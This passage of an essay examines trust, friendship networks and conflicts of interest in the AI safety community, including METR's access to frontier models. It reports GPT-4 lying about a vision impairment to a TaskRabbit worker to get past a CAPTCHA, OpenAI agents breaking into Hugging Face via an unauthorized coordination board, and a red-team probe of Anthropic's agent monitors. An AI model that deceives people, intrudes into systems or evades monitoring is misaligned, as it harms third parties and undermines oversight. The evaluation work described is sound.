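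The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that contact depends on a few people. But when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration comes from the shape of the whole network, in which a few people write papers with a great many others. The test of distance gives clearer evidence of a divide. A safety researcher and an ethics researcher are within five steps of each other in 16.9% of pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. About half of the authors in the network had a record that mixed the two subjects, so the two camps are less distinct than the 83.1% suggests.

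The study also leaves out preprints, company reports, blog posts and everything before 2020. A researcher who published only on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where many people in the Berkeley network debated, would not appear. The people missing from the data may well have been more isolated from AI ethics than those in it.

A co-authorship network cannot show who was friends with whom. Dario Amodei and Holden Karnofsky lived in the same house and became brothers-in-law, but the network shows no tie between them unless they wrote a conference paper together that it includes. It does link two people on a thirty-author paper, even though they may never have spoken. People also write papers with others who know the same methods, just as heart surgeons presumably publish mostly with other heart surgeons. Even when two co-authors are close friends, they may have become friends through working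 on the paper. To separate friendship from shared expertise, a researcher would need to know who lived and socialized together, and then check whether those people collaborated more than others with the same interests.

Transformer reported more direct complaints about groupthink. One was about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how the internal parts of an AI model produce its behavior. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in the field "misguided" and attributed that surge to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Researchers who study language processing complained that newcomers to interpretability ignored mainstream academic venues and so tended to reinvent existing methods. If they were right, insularity wasted some of the time the field had saved by skipping peer review.

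Yet the subject also spread among people outside the network. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who come from academic language research, wrote in 2024 that some of their colleagues had taken it up because students wanted advisers and funders wanted people to give grants to. Money and student demand can concentrate a field on one topic even when its researchers aren't friends.

Another complaint concerns research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A group of researchers compared this work to studies of ape language some 50 years ago, when scientists who hoped to find language read too much into what the animals did. The critics noted that most papers claiming to find scheming came from a small, overlapping set of authors in a tight-knit community that had argued AI could soon match or surpass human intelligence. They took the risk seriously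 and wanted stronger evidence for it. The overlap among authors is similar to the problem with vouchers, because five papers from the same circle may be much weaker evidence than five independent findings.

Outside checks could correct this, but they seem to be uncommon. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Keivan Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result. He coded them alone, and with only ten papers, the true share citing such a check could be as high as 28%. Nine of the ten did discuss their own limitations in some detail. This pilot study had no comparison group of ordinary AI papers, which may cite outside checks just as rarely.

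David Krueger, the Montreal professor, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual academic venues. In a 2023 LessWrong post, he listed three common answers. Some researchers said they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it, some said they didn't know how to write a machine learning paper, and some said, "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

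## What did friendships with AI company employees bring, and what did they compromise?

Staff at frontier AI companies know things about their models that outsiders can't look up, so a safety researcher at a nonprofit gains a lot from having a friend at one. Private conversations with these friends probably became a more valuable source of early information after about 2022, when, according to Transformer, companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI began to restrict what their staff could publish. One former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff combing through papers for unflattering implications.

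A friend inside can also introduce the researcher to the team that decides who may test a new model, or recommend her for a job. But these favors give her a reason not to criticize the company in public, since she may embarrass her friend, lose her access and spoil her chances of working there. Transformer's interviewees thought people generally handled this tension in good faith, but the outlet concluded that the ties at least create the appearance of a conflict of interest.

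### How METR got to test GPT-4 and Claude

METR, the nonprofit that tests frontier models, began in 2022 as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in Berkeley, which former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano had founded. Beth Barnes started the team after working at DeepMind and then spending three years at OpenAI. Henshall (2024), in *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, reports that she left OpenAI partly because she thought a neutral outside organization should develop safety tests. She also described herself as one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees and expected to be more effective outside.

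The team's advisers had ties of their own. The old home page of ARC Evals lists Anthropic and OpenAI as partners and Christiano and Holden Karnofsky as advisers. Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded Anthropic, whose models the team tested. His foundation, Open Philanthropy, recommended about $1.5 million in grants to ARC in 2022. Christiano is married to a senior AI adviser at the same foundation.

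In *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), an interview on the AXRP podcast, Barnes said OpenAI had approached her team through its general red-teaming program, in which outsiders try to find a model's faults before release. Anthropic gave the team early access to Claude in a similar way. Few people had thought as much about testing models for dangerous abilities, and OpenAI already knew Barnes's work because she had done some of it there. Her professional record could explain the invitation without any friendship, although a stranger with the same ideas might have had trouble getting noticed.

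The team wanted to know whether a model could get money, rent a server and copy itself there without human help. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, Barnes describes how the researchers gave GPT-4 a task and a list of tools, let it choose an action, carried the action out and told it the result. Because GPT-4 had no good way to browse the internet, a person clicked on links for it. In one test it asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment.

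ARC Evals could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on examples of a task), so the researchers corrected some of its mistakes by hand and checked whether it could then continue. Even the most capable public models seemed unable to take fairly basic steps toward copying themselves, but the team cautioned that its tests weren't yet robust. Early access let the team look for this danger before GPT-4 was released to the public, but didn't give them everything they needed to rule it out.

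They also worked under nondisclosure agreements and had to ask the companies' permission to publish. Barnes told AXRP that her organization had no power over the companies and that nobody should think of it as overseeing them. She compared its role to measuring the air quality in a chicken barn, rather than writing angry letters or making undercover recordings.

### The risk of losing access

Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, questioned whether METR was in a position to do even this. He pointed out to Henshall that Barnes had worked at OpenAI and that no company had to let METR in, so an evaluator who criticized a company could lose access. He also feared that companies would use early, unreliable tests to make continued development look safe. Barnes agreed that it would be best to stop building larger models until people understood the risks better, and that governments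 should require companies to admit evaluators. Until then, she thought a flawed testing plan that others could improve was better than none.

METR required its staff to sell any financial interests in companies that built the kind of system they tested. Such a rule is easy to write and check, but a rule about friendships would be hard to write and, as at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, might exclude too many people.

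An evaluator's fear of losing access can mislead the public even if she never lies. Suppose she tests 100 models and finds a serious problem in 20. If her access is secure, she publishes 19 of the problems and leaves out one, perhaps because she misjudges it. Of the 81 models she hasn't criticized, one has a serious problem. If she fears losing access and publishes only half of the problems, ten of the 90 models she hasn't criticized have one. The chance that a model she hasn't criticized has a serious problem rises from about 1% to 11%. Readers who don't know how freely she can speak can't tell which figure applies.

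### Evaluators inside the companies

METR's access grew over the next three years. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that when METR tested GPT-5, OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading. In early 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents (models that carry out tasks independently) and found several new vulnerabilities.

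Other testers fared worse. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that some evaluators had days instead of weeks to examine a model. Many shared a connection with other testers and quickly reached its usage limit.

METR had called for independent investigations of the most serious AI agent incidents, and it carried one out after OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging Face in July 2026. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They studied how the agents had used an unauthorized message board to coordinate the attack.

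For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, OpenAI defined which days counted as part of the incident and could redact the report. The investigators wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. A reader of the LessWrong version still criticized OpenAI for demanding severe restrictions and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. The reader wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates American plane crashes.

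In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman said on September 12 that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators more access. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, and that Anthropic would pay for Accenture's work directly. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Using a large consulting firm instead of friends can therefore replace a personal conflict of interest with a commercial one.

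Anthropic's arrangement with METR addresses some of these problems. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* explains that evaluators must not own shares in the company or take its money. Anthropic can't forbid METR from publishing its analysis, but can ask it to redact information in a few categories agreed beforehand.

| Period | What METR or its predecessor did | Access | Main limits |
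|---|---|---|---|
| By March 2023 | Tested GPT-4 and Claude | Early versions of the models | No fine-tuning of GPT-4, and publication only with permission |
| Mid-2025 | Tested GPT-5 before release | The model and OpenAI's answers to a checklist | Relied partly on what OpenAI reported about itself |
| Early 2026 | Tested Anthropic's monitoring of its agents | One person for three weeks | Covered only some of the systems |
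| August 2026 | Investigated OpenAI's agents | Three people over six days on the premises | OpenAI set the period and could redact |
| From October 2026 | Assesses risks at Anthropic | Six people, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | No user data, legal matters or details of model architecture |

The progression suggests that past work for a company made the next request easier. This kind of trust need not involve friendship. Written terms now cover some of what the early arrangements left to goodwill, but those terms are still voluntary. Outside evaluators still have much less power than the companies they assess and no uniform rules to rely on, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported.

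Evaluators still depend on particular employees. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had blamed the way he communicated with METR, without giving him details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations, and he denied sharing any of its intellectual property.

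OpenAI, however, said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, as KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported, and it denied punishing anyone for raising safety concerns. Outsiders who haven't seen the messages can't tell who is right. If OpenAI is right, a close working relationship led its employees to tell an outside organization more than they should have, but if the researchers are right, a company can weaken an evaluator's access by dismissing the employees who talk to the evaluator. Korbak described professional contact with METR and did not mention a friendship.

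### A grant and a seat on OpenAI's board

Open Philanthropy tried to gain influence over OpenAI as well as information about it. In 2017 it recommended a grant of $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. The foundation disclosed that Dario Amodei and Christiano, both then at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

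The foundation expected the partnership to do more good than the money. Karnofsky's ties made this plausible, because he could learn from people he knew well whether OpenAI took safety seriously. But those ties also meant that two of the foundation's AI advisers worked for the organization it was about to fund. Amodei and Christiano may have given excellent advice. Disclosure lets readers allow for possible bias, but it doesn't replace a second opinion from an adviser who didn't work at OpenAI.

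Karnofsky left the board in 2021, the year his wife and brother-in-law launched Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board the same year. On November 17, 2023, she and three other directors fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and Toner lost her board seat.

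The directors used their legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but they could not make the dismissal last. Employees had jobs and valuable shares to protect, and many were loyal to Altman. A board seat that the foundation first got through money and personal connections could not outweigh that. The episode shows that knowing a few people at the top of a company is a poor substitute for support among the rest of its staff. The seat may still have been useful during the six years before, since a director may influence many smaller decisions that never become public.

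### What former employees had agreed not to say

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to disparage the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. After the report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce these terms.

These agreements were a problem for anyone who relied on friends for news of OpenAI. A friend who had left might seem free to speak, so they could take her silence as a good sign when she had promised not to criticize the company. The secrecy clause made this worse by preventing her from explaining her silence.

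Barnes had signed one when she left in 2022. She told AXRP that she had understood it to allow obviously true and reasonable statements, though she had asked only the OpenAI employee handling her departure. She then largely forgot about it. The nondisclosure terms already covered anything she had learned in private, so the extra promise restricted only what she could say about public information. She sold her OpenAI equity in 2023, so she may still have held it when her team tested GPT-4. At some point she also made a binding pledge to give 80% of the equity to charity. There is no sign that any of this changed the results, but readers of the GPT-4 tests could not have taken the secret agreement into account.

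### Employees who acted together

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI or still did, and six withheld their names. The group asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism of risks, to create an anonymous way to raise concerns, and to promise not to retaliate against employees who went public after other channels had failed. One of the organizers, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, although he believed this would cost him most of his family's wealth.

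Trust would have been useful to the group, because a colleague who was asked to sign the letter might have told a manager. But the signatories did not publish an account of who approached whom, so it is only a guess that friendship helped them.

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 had about a hundred times as many signatories. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger Zvi quotes Jasmine Wang as saying that she and 1,385 others signed it to ask the US government to pace AI development. She guessed that this was 8 to 10% of all employees at frontier AI companies, which would imply roughly 14,000 to 17,000 employees in total.

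The letter's 1,385 signatures may have come through chains of friends, with each signatory persuading two or three more, or a few organizers may have sent a link to thousands of strangers. The list of names would look the same either way. Another person whom Zvi quotes credited Wang, Korbak and Balesni with central roles in the letter, METR's investigation and an attempt to agree on a safety standard across companies. This suggests that a few people connected several efforts, which would fit Burt's argument about the value of linking separate groups, but it isn't evidence about how they gathered the signatures.

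### Trusting the people in charge

In 2023, Oliver Habryka complained that he could barely judge Anthropic's leaders better than FTX's, as part of a wider worry about closeness to AI companies. In the messages published in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, he summarized Anthropic's plan as doing a lot of research that makes AI more capable in order to have a say when AI becomes dangerous, and then behaving more responsibly than its rivals. He thought the plan might work, but the research would speed up AI development right away, while the benefit depended on how a few people would act years later, under great pressure and with a lot of money at stake.

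Living with the founders would not have settled that question, and most people in the community had to rely on the opinions of those who had lived with them. Embedded evaluators are a partial answer to Habryka because they can check what a company is doing now without judging its leaders' character, but they can't predict what the leaders will do later.

Habryka also thought the EA community was socially close to many leading researchers who worked on making AI more capable. He thought this gave people a reason to present the same work as both safety research and progress in AI, because doing so raised their standing. He believed the community had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and he would have preferred that none of them existed.

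In October 2022 Habryka wrote that several influential people had recently asked him to delete posts and comments on LessWrong or threaten their authors with moderation. One claim they wanted him to act against was that OpenAI didn't seem to take AI alignment very seriously. None of them had posted a reply disputing it. Habryka usually attributed such requests to concern about reputation, and he didn't say that any came from OpenAI employees or their friends. The requests are still an example of how a community can protect its relations with a company without being asked to.

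He was describing his own impressions while deciding whether to give up a project, and he suspected that some of his gloom came from his social world becoming more professional. Some people had told him they thought more clearly after moving away from Berkeley, but he wasn't sure their work had improved.

### Epoch AI and Mechanize

Ties with AI companies can also cause trouble when people on the safety side start their own company. In April 2025, three researchers from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies and forecasts AI progress, launched Mechanize, a startup that would provide training data to help AI replace human workers. According to one forum commenter, Epoch had received $9 million from Open Philanthropy.

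Chris Leong, who writes about AI safety on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the move incredibly damaging to trust. He argued that forecasters need to hear from people with different views, and that people share information with them freely because they don't expect forecasters to use it to speed up AI for profit. He thought funders would now find it harder to justify supporting Epoch, even though its work was very good. He recommended more careful hiring, because employees keep the skills and standing they gained when they leave.

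Matthew Barnett, one of the founders, appears to have answered him in a later discussion of the company's plan to automate software engineering. He thought automating this work was unlikely to set off a runaway acceleration in software progress. Even if it did, he thought faster AI development would be good for the world because it would bring medical, technological and economic benefits sooner to people alive today. He saw no predictable long-term harm large enough to outweigh those benefits.

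If Barnett was right about the effects of AI, starting Mechanize was not harmful. Leong found this defense unpersuasive and asked why Barnett hadn't stayed at Epoch. But Leong asked other readers not to vote the comment below zero, because he thought it deserved a hearing.

Other readers saw a problem with Leong's remedy. One argued that Epoch couldn't hire people with varied opinions and also be sure that none would later start a company like Mechanize. Someone who thinks advanced AI is decades away, as one of the founders did, may honestly see nothing wrong with automating jobs. If Epoch hired only people who expected dangerous AI soon, its forecasts would repeat the views it had selected for. Another reader replied that Epoch had other choices, because a person can expect advanced AI to take a long time and still think it too dangerous to rush.

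Leong would support someone diligent, honest, wise and responsible even if their views were in many ways the opposite of his. He wanted shared values mainly where he couldn't count on those qualities. The critics in the thread had expected restraint that Epoch's staff may never have promised. They did not accuse the founders of leaking confidential information or breaking a contract.

One reader was more concerned about money. Researchers who are optimistic about AI can easily find well-paid work that depends on their staying optimistic, and this reader thought the difference in rewards would distort the debate even if everyone was honest.

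## What happens to trust when a community outgrows its friendships?

Critics of Mechanize had counted on an understanding that Epoch's staff may never have shared. Such misunderstandings become more likely as a field grows, because each member knows a smaller fraction of the others well.

A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of possible friendships grows much faster than the group. Suppose, generously, that one person can know 150 others well enough to vouch for them.

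| People in the field | Pairs | Share of the others one person can know |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1,770 | All of them |
| 400 (estimate for 2022) | 79,800 | 38% |
| 1,100 (estimate for 2025) | 604,450 | 14% |

The last two rows use one researcher's estimates. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of technical staff doubled, while the number of people in policy and other nontechnical work grew fivefold. A reader thought the researcher had missed dozens of organizations, so the true total for 2025 may be higher. Even if nobody had left since 2022, almost two-thirds of the people in the field in 2025 would have joined since then.

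Vouching can survive this growth better than closure can. If everyone in a field of 1,100 knows 150 others, spread at random, two strangers will have about 20 acquaintances in common, so a funder can usually find somebody who knows an applicant. But if one member cheats another, the victim will also know only about 20 of the cheater's other contacts. The remaining 130 or so will hear about it only if people pass the news on, whereas in a field of 60 the victim could have warned everyone directly.

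People who actually know each other cluster in offices, houses and cities. News of bad conduct may still reach everyone within a cluster, but someone who moves to another can leave a bad reputation behind.

### Spending the trust of the early years

Oliver Habryka worried about growth for a different reason. In 2022, while the FTX Future Fund was making its first grants, he wrote a memo for a private conference of people working on AI alignment and EA community building. He later published it as *On funding, trust relationships, and scaling our community* (2022).

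Habryka began with startups. A company's first employees have time for ten-hour conversations, and many of them later run whole departments. As the company grows, they use up the trust they built early on, because they can no longer tell which new colleagues believe in the company and which want a share of the profits. When the founders leave, the company loses those relationships and handles crises less well. Habryka wasn't sure how well this described startups and was even less sure that it applied to a community.

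He nevertheless thought EA had reached the second stage. It had a lot of visible money and was involved in politics, so nobody could be confident why a newcomer had turned up at one of its conferences. He predicted that within five years, a substantial fraction of EA's leaders would each have someone working full-time to get money, power or status out of them. These people would study a leader's preferences and rehearse what to say at parties. Habryka had seen something similar around the investor Peter Thiel. Academics in competitive fields had also told him that about half their lunch conversations were about impressing committees and getting good positions.

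He feared that the community would become a "market for lemons". The economist George Akerlof used the phrase in 1970 to explain how the used-car market can fail. Sellers know whether their car is good or a lemon, but buyers don't. If half the cars are worth $10,000 and half $4,000, a buyer will offer at most $7,000. Owners who won't sell a good car for less than $8,000 then withdraw, and only the lemons are left. Once buyers realize this, they offer $4,000, and the good cars stay unsold even though buyers would have paid more than $8,000 for a car they knew was good.

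Habryka didn't spell out how this would work in a community, but the likely steps are similar. A funder who can't tell committed applicants from pretenders has to treat both with suspicion, and asks for more paperwork. A committed researcher with a good job elsewhere may decide the grant isn't worth the trouble, while someone who writes proposals for a living has less reason to give up. The average applicant gets worse, which gives the funder more reason to be suspicious.

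A car buyer usually discovers a lemon within months, but a funder may never discover a bad grant. One reader of the memo pointed out that many EA grants pay people to learn new skills, which leaves little to inspect afterward. Funders also expect most ambitious projects to fail, so one failure is weak evidence about the person who ran the project.

The same reader suggested paying less. Lightcone's policy was to pay 30% below industry salaries, which puts off people who mainly want money and could earn more elsewhere. The reader admitted that lower pay would do nothing about well-meaning people who are bad at their jobs. It also wouldn't deter anyone who couldn't get an industry job.

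Habryka noticed that people who had once accepted very low salaries felt much worse about it when less committed colleagues earned far more. This resembles what Akerlof described, except that the committed people stayed and became less willing to make the sacrifice that had set them apart.

### The forecast so far

Habryka's five-year prediction runs until mid-2027, and nobody has counted how many leaders have a full-time flatterer. Some early evidence supported him. In January 2023, Ben Pace reported that someone he had interviewed at the Lightcone Offices often couldn't tell whether newcomers were interested in the research or in how to get rewarded, because their questions sounded the same either way. Another visitor told Pace he was looking for the next Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano, but knew little about Yudkowsky and had picked up the phrase from a colleague.

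By then, FTX's bankruptcy had removed much of the money that Habryka expected to attract such people. He had warned in the memo that donors might take their resources back if they disliked how people used them, and that organizations could be surprised by how little of the "pledged" money ever arrived. Future Fund grantees had this surprise within months, but because of the donor's fraud rather than his disappointment with them.

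Habryka also thought the community might split into factions or find new ways to build trust. In a 2026 essay, Matt Reardon, a former adviser at 80,000 Hours, describes something between the two. He says the FTX collapse sped up a change already under way, in which organizations offered decent salaries and proper personnel policies and stopped expecting staff to share the movement's philosophy. An accountant could work for an AI safety group without taking a giving pledge or becoming a vegan. One of Reardon's readers, who doesn't work on AI, said people like them now got less out of the EA community, professionally and socially, than in 2022.

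If Reardon is right, AI safety coped with growth partly by arranging its work to require less personal trust between colleagues. He regretted some of this and was starting a project to revive local EA groups, so he had a reason to stress what the movement had lost. Another reader doubted that anyone could revive it, and quoted an argument that a community's shared norms and mutual knowledge depend on its whole history, which nobody can repeat.

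### How fast can newcomers learn?

A reader of Habryka's memo proposed a model of how much growth a community can survive. It combines a person's knowledge, habits of reasoning and grasp of the community's culture into a single score. Newcomers learn from existing members, and they learn faster when they have more to learn and when there are more members to teach each of them. In symbols:

points learned in a year = k × (A − s) × (M / N)

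A is the community's average score, s is the newcomer's score, M is the number of existing members and N is the number of newcomers. The constant k stands for how well the community teaches.

In an invented example, a community has 100 members who all score 100, its newcomers score zero, and k is 0.1. If 20 newcomers join, each learns 50 points in the first year, and the average falls to about 92. If 100 join, each learns only 10 points, and the average falls to 55. The next people to join then have less to learn from those around them.

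The reader compared this to blackjack, where a player wants a high total but loses everything by going over 21. A community gives up some potential influence by growing too slowly, but it may lose its culture for good if it grows too fast. Another reader gave the example of early online forums, where new students arrived every September and gradually picked up the customs. Around 1993, newcomers began arriving year-round in such numbers that the old users could no longer teach them, and the customs changed permanently.

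A third reader asked why a lower average should matter if the community's total went up. In the example, both versions of the community end the year with 11,000 points, because the members can do only so much teaching, however many newcomers share it. But people rarely arrive knowing nothing. If the newcomers start at 40, the community that admits 100 ends the year with 14,600 points, compared with 11,400 for the one that admits 20. A larger community may well get more done, particularly if it recruits people who are already good at something it needs.

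The model's author replied that such growth would leave the existing members in place but end the community, because trust and discussion would dwindle. Further recruitment would then enlarge a different group with the same name. This argument is more plausible for work that relies on shared judgment, such as choosing research directions, than for payroll.

From 2022 to 2025 the field grew by about 40% a year, so there were about two and a half existing members for each newcomer to learn from. Nobody has measured k, so the model can't be used to tell whether this was too fast.

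### Can a warning cause distrust?

One reader worried that the predictions in memos like Habryka's could be self-fulfilling. When people expect a currency to lose value, they spend it quickly, which makes it lose value. Members who expect newcomers to be grifters may likewise stop sharing information with them, and honest newcomers will then have no reason to be open either. Habryka shared this worry and had no good solution.

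Another reader thought Habryka exaggerated the danger. The reader argued that growth doesn't end old friendships, and that as long as the movement's leaders and grantmakers remained committed to its aims, an influx of dishonest people would mostly make it harder to choose grantees. Funders might then make fewer grants, which would be bad but not fatal. Habryka answered that leaders respond to their surroundings too. He had seen people who cared a lot about honesty adopt looser standards after moving to places that valued it less. The reader accepted this but thought long-standing members might instead react against the newcomers by setting themselves apart.

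If the first 60 people were all friends, their 1,770 friendships would make up only 0.3% of the pairs in a field of 1,100. These friendships matter much more than that share suggests, because early members run many of the organizations and control much of the money. But if the founders keep trusting each other while newcomers have to prove themselves, an inner circle forms.

### Why Lightcone closed its offices

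Habryka came to think that he had helped to create an inner circle. In an October 2022 message, later published in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, he wrote that inner circles in the Bay Area had become much worse since Lightcone and Constellation opened and more money and status became available. Although he was one of the best-connected people in the community, he had worried about being left out of something important.

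He had also felt strong social pressure to keep interesting but slightly awkward people out of the offices. He gave in, and later called this "probably a terrible mistake". Pace pointed out that an office does need to keep out people who frighten the others. But social ease is poor evidence of honesty or research ability, and a field that began among people most academics considered fringe had particular reason not to select for it.

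Pace complained about careerism. He thought many newcomers wanted an interesting, well-paid job among pleasant people, or had noticed that the community gave out money with few questions. In the offices' last year, he had admitted people mainly for their good standing in the movement. He no longer believed good standing showed that someone cared about ethics or had done great work.

Trust can become circular when a community grows too large for its gatekeepers to know everyone. A large grant helped a researcher get a desk at Lightcone, and a desk there could make the next funder more confident in her. She might collect several endorsements without anybody examining her work again. Pace had seen reputations form on little evidence. One person with a background in another field listed biological risk as an area of expertise after less than a year in the community.

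The most important reason was doubt about the community as a whole. Habryka had justified the offices by assuming that the community was roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems, so helping it grow would do good. He had begun to doubt this before FTX collapsed, and the collapse greatly increased his doubts. If the community was speeding up dangerous AI or tolerating dishonesty, better offices would help it do more harm, even if its members were all close friends.

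Habryka also questioned his own motives. He observed that people who feel alienated by a more professional environment, as he did, often cling to habits that no longer suit their situation, then invent "fancy rationalizations" for preferring the past. These doubts don't refute his criticisms, and Pace shared several of them. But the two men ran the same organization and had discussed the decision, so their views are not independent.

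By early 2025 Lightcone was running another shared space, Lighthaven, which mostly hosts events and programs. It has 10 to 20 permanent residents, including Lightcone's own staff, far fewer than the old offices had. Lighthaven also charges for most things, so a guest who pays for a room doesn't have to convince the owner that he is there for the right reasons. A member of the team said that charging had made the social dynamics "a lot less weird and sycophantic".

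### Anthropic's new donors

Anthropic's stock market debut on November 19, 2026, is likely to bring in far more money than FTX ever offered. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that each of the company's seven founders was worth about $3.7 billion and had pledged to give away 80%, or about $21 billion between them. By November, the same pledge was worth $112 billion at the offering price (*'Voluntary, revocable'*, Canelakes, 2026). The company and its staff have also made commitments.

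| Source of the gifts | Estimated value | Who chooses the recipients | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The founders' pledge | $112 billion at $83 a share | The founders, who haven't decided yet | They can legally withdraw it |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $80 billion at $95 a share | The company | It has announced no timetable |
| Shares pledged by staff | $23 billion at $95 a share | The employees | Many can't give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
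| Anthropic's match for staff gifts | $53 billion at $95 a share | It follows the employees' gifts | It depends on staff keeping their pledges |

The last three figures are TechCrunch's estimates, reported in Canelakes and UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. They change with the share price, which had fallen to $87.64 by November 23. Much of the money will go to causes such as global health and animal welfare. But if AI safety organizations received 1% of the staff gifts and the match, they would get $760 million, more than six times what the four main funds granted in 2022.

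Most of these donors probably don't belong to the old circle of friends. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in the donation program, and KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* puts the staff at 5,300. Only a little over 60 current and former employees have pledged a tenth of their income through Giving What We Can, according to a Financial Times count cited in Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. But the company matches long-serving employees' donations three to one and newer employees' one to one, and early staff probably hold more shares. The founders' interest in charity also predates the company. As doctoral students, Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan spent a car ride to an event discussing which causes could do the most good.

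Charities have started to approach Anthropic's staff. Some employees have invited charity representatives to the company's San Francisco offices to help plan their giving, according to Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026). Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on wild animal welfare, told the Associated Press that anyone who could get a future billionaire's email address or phone number would be "knocking down their door". His own charity tried to be gentle in its approach. Some members of the EA movement have worried that every charity will pitch to the staff directly and that a few will mislead them.

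This is the closest match so far to Habryka's prediction, with two differences. The people getting so much attention are newly rich employees rather than the movement's leaders, and most of those approaching them are openly raising funds rather than pretending to be friends.

Shorb had met a couple of Anthropic employees but thought his relationships with philanthropic advisers might matter more. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* names several advisers who could handle the money, including Longview Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving, which invites donors of more than $250,000 a year to join its funds for particular causes. An engineer with a demanding job and sudden wealth can reasonably leave the choice of charities to specialists. But charities will then compete for the attention of a few advisers, and a charity the advisers don't know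 may be no better off than before.

Coefficient Giving has acknowledged that it provides a large share of AI safety funding, and has asked for other funders who would correct its blind spots. As Transformer pointed out, new donors can't correct those blind spots if they follow Coefficient Giving's advice. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects it to grow but not to dominate.

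Some likely recipients also have the job of criticizing Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who now works there, has written that many of its employees are socially integrated into the AI safety community and could become a major source of donations for nonprofits that might review the company. METR turns down money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk, and says its practice has generally been stricter than that. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR and MIRI had published no policy on gifts from these companies' employees by March 2026, so each could have to decide whether to take a friend's money after the friend has offered it.

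## What happened when trust was misplaced?

In 2022, the FTX Future Fund gave many AI safety organizations money from Sam Bankman-Fried, a wealthy member of their community who had known leaders of effective altruism for nine years. In 2018, some of his former colleagues had warned those leaders about his honesty. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and he is now serving a 25-year sentence for fraud.

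### Alameda's first lenders and staff

Bankman-Fried met Will MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who had co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), in 2013 while studying at MIT. According to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, MacAskill persuaded him that he could do the most good by taking a well-paid job in finance and giving the money away. In the fall of 2017, Bankman-Fried and Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of CEA, launched the cryptocurrency trading firm Alameda Research. They planned to donate half its profits to EA causes, and nearly all of the early staff were effective altruists who had joined for that reason.

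The first money came from the same circle. Luke Ding, a former currency trader who gave to EA causes, invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn lent Alameda $110 million worth of the cryptocurrency Ether. TIME's sources said that without EA donors, the firm would have needed months to raise close to that much and would never have got such good terms. Few other cases have such direct testimony that belonging to the network sped up funding. A 25-year-old therefore quickly gained control of $116 million, and within months his closest colleagues decided that he was a liar.

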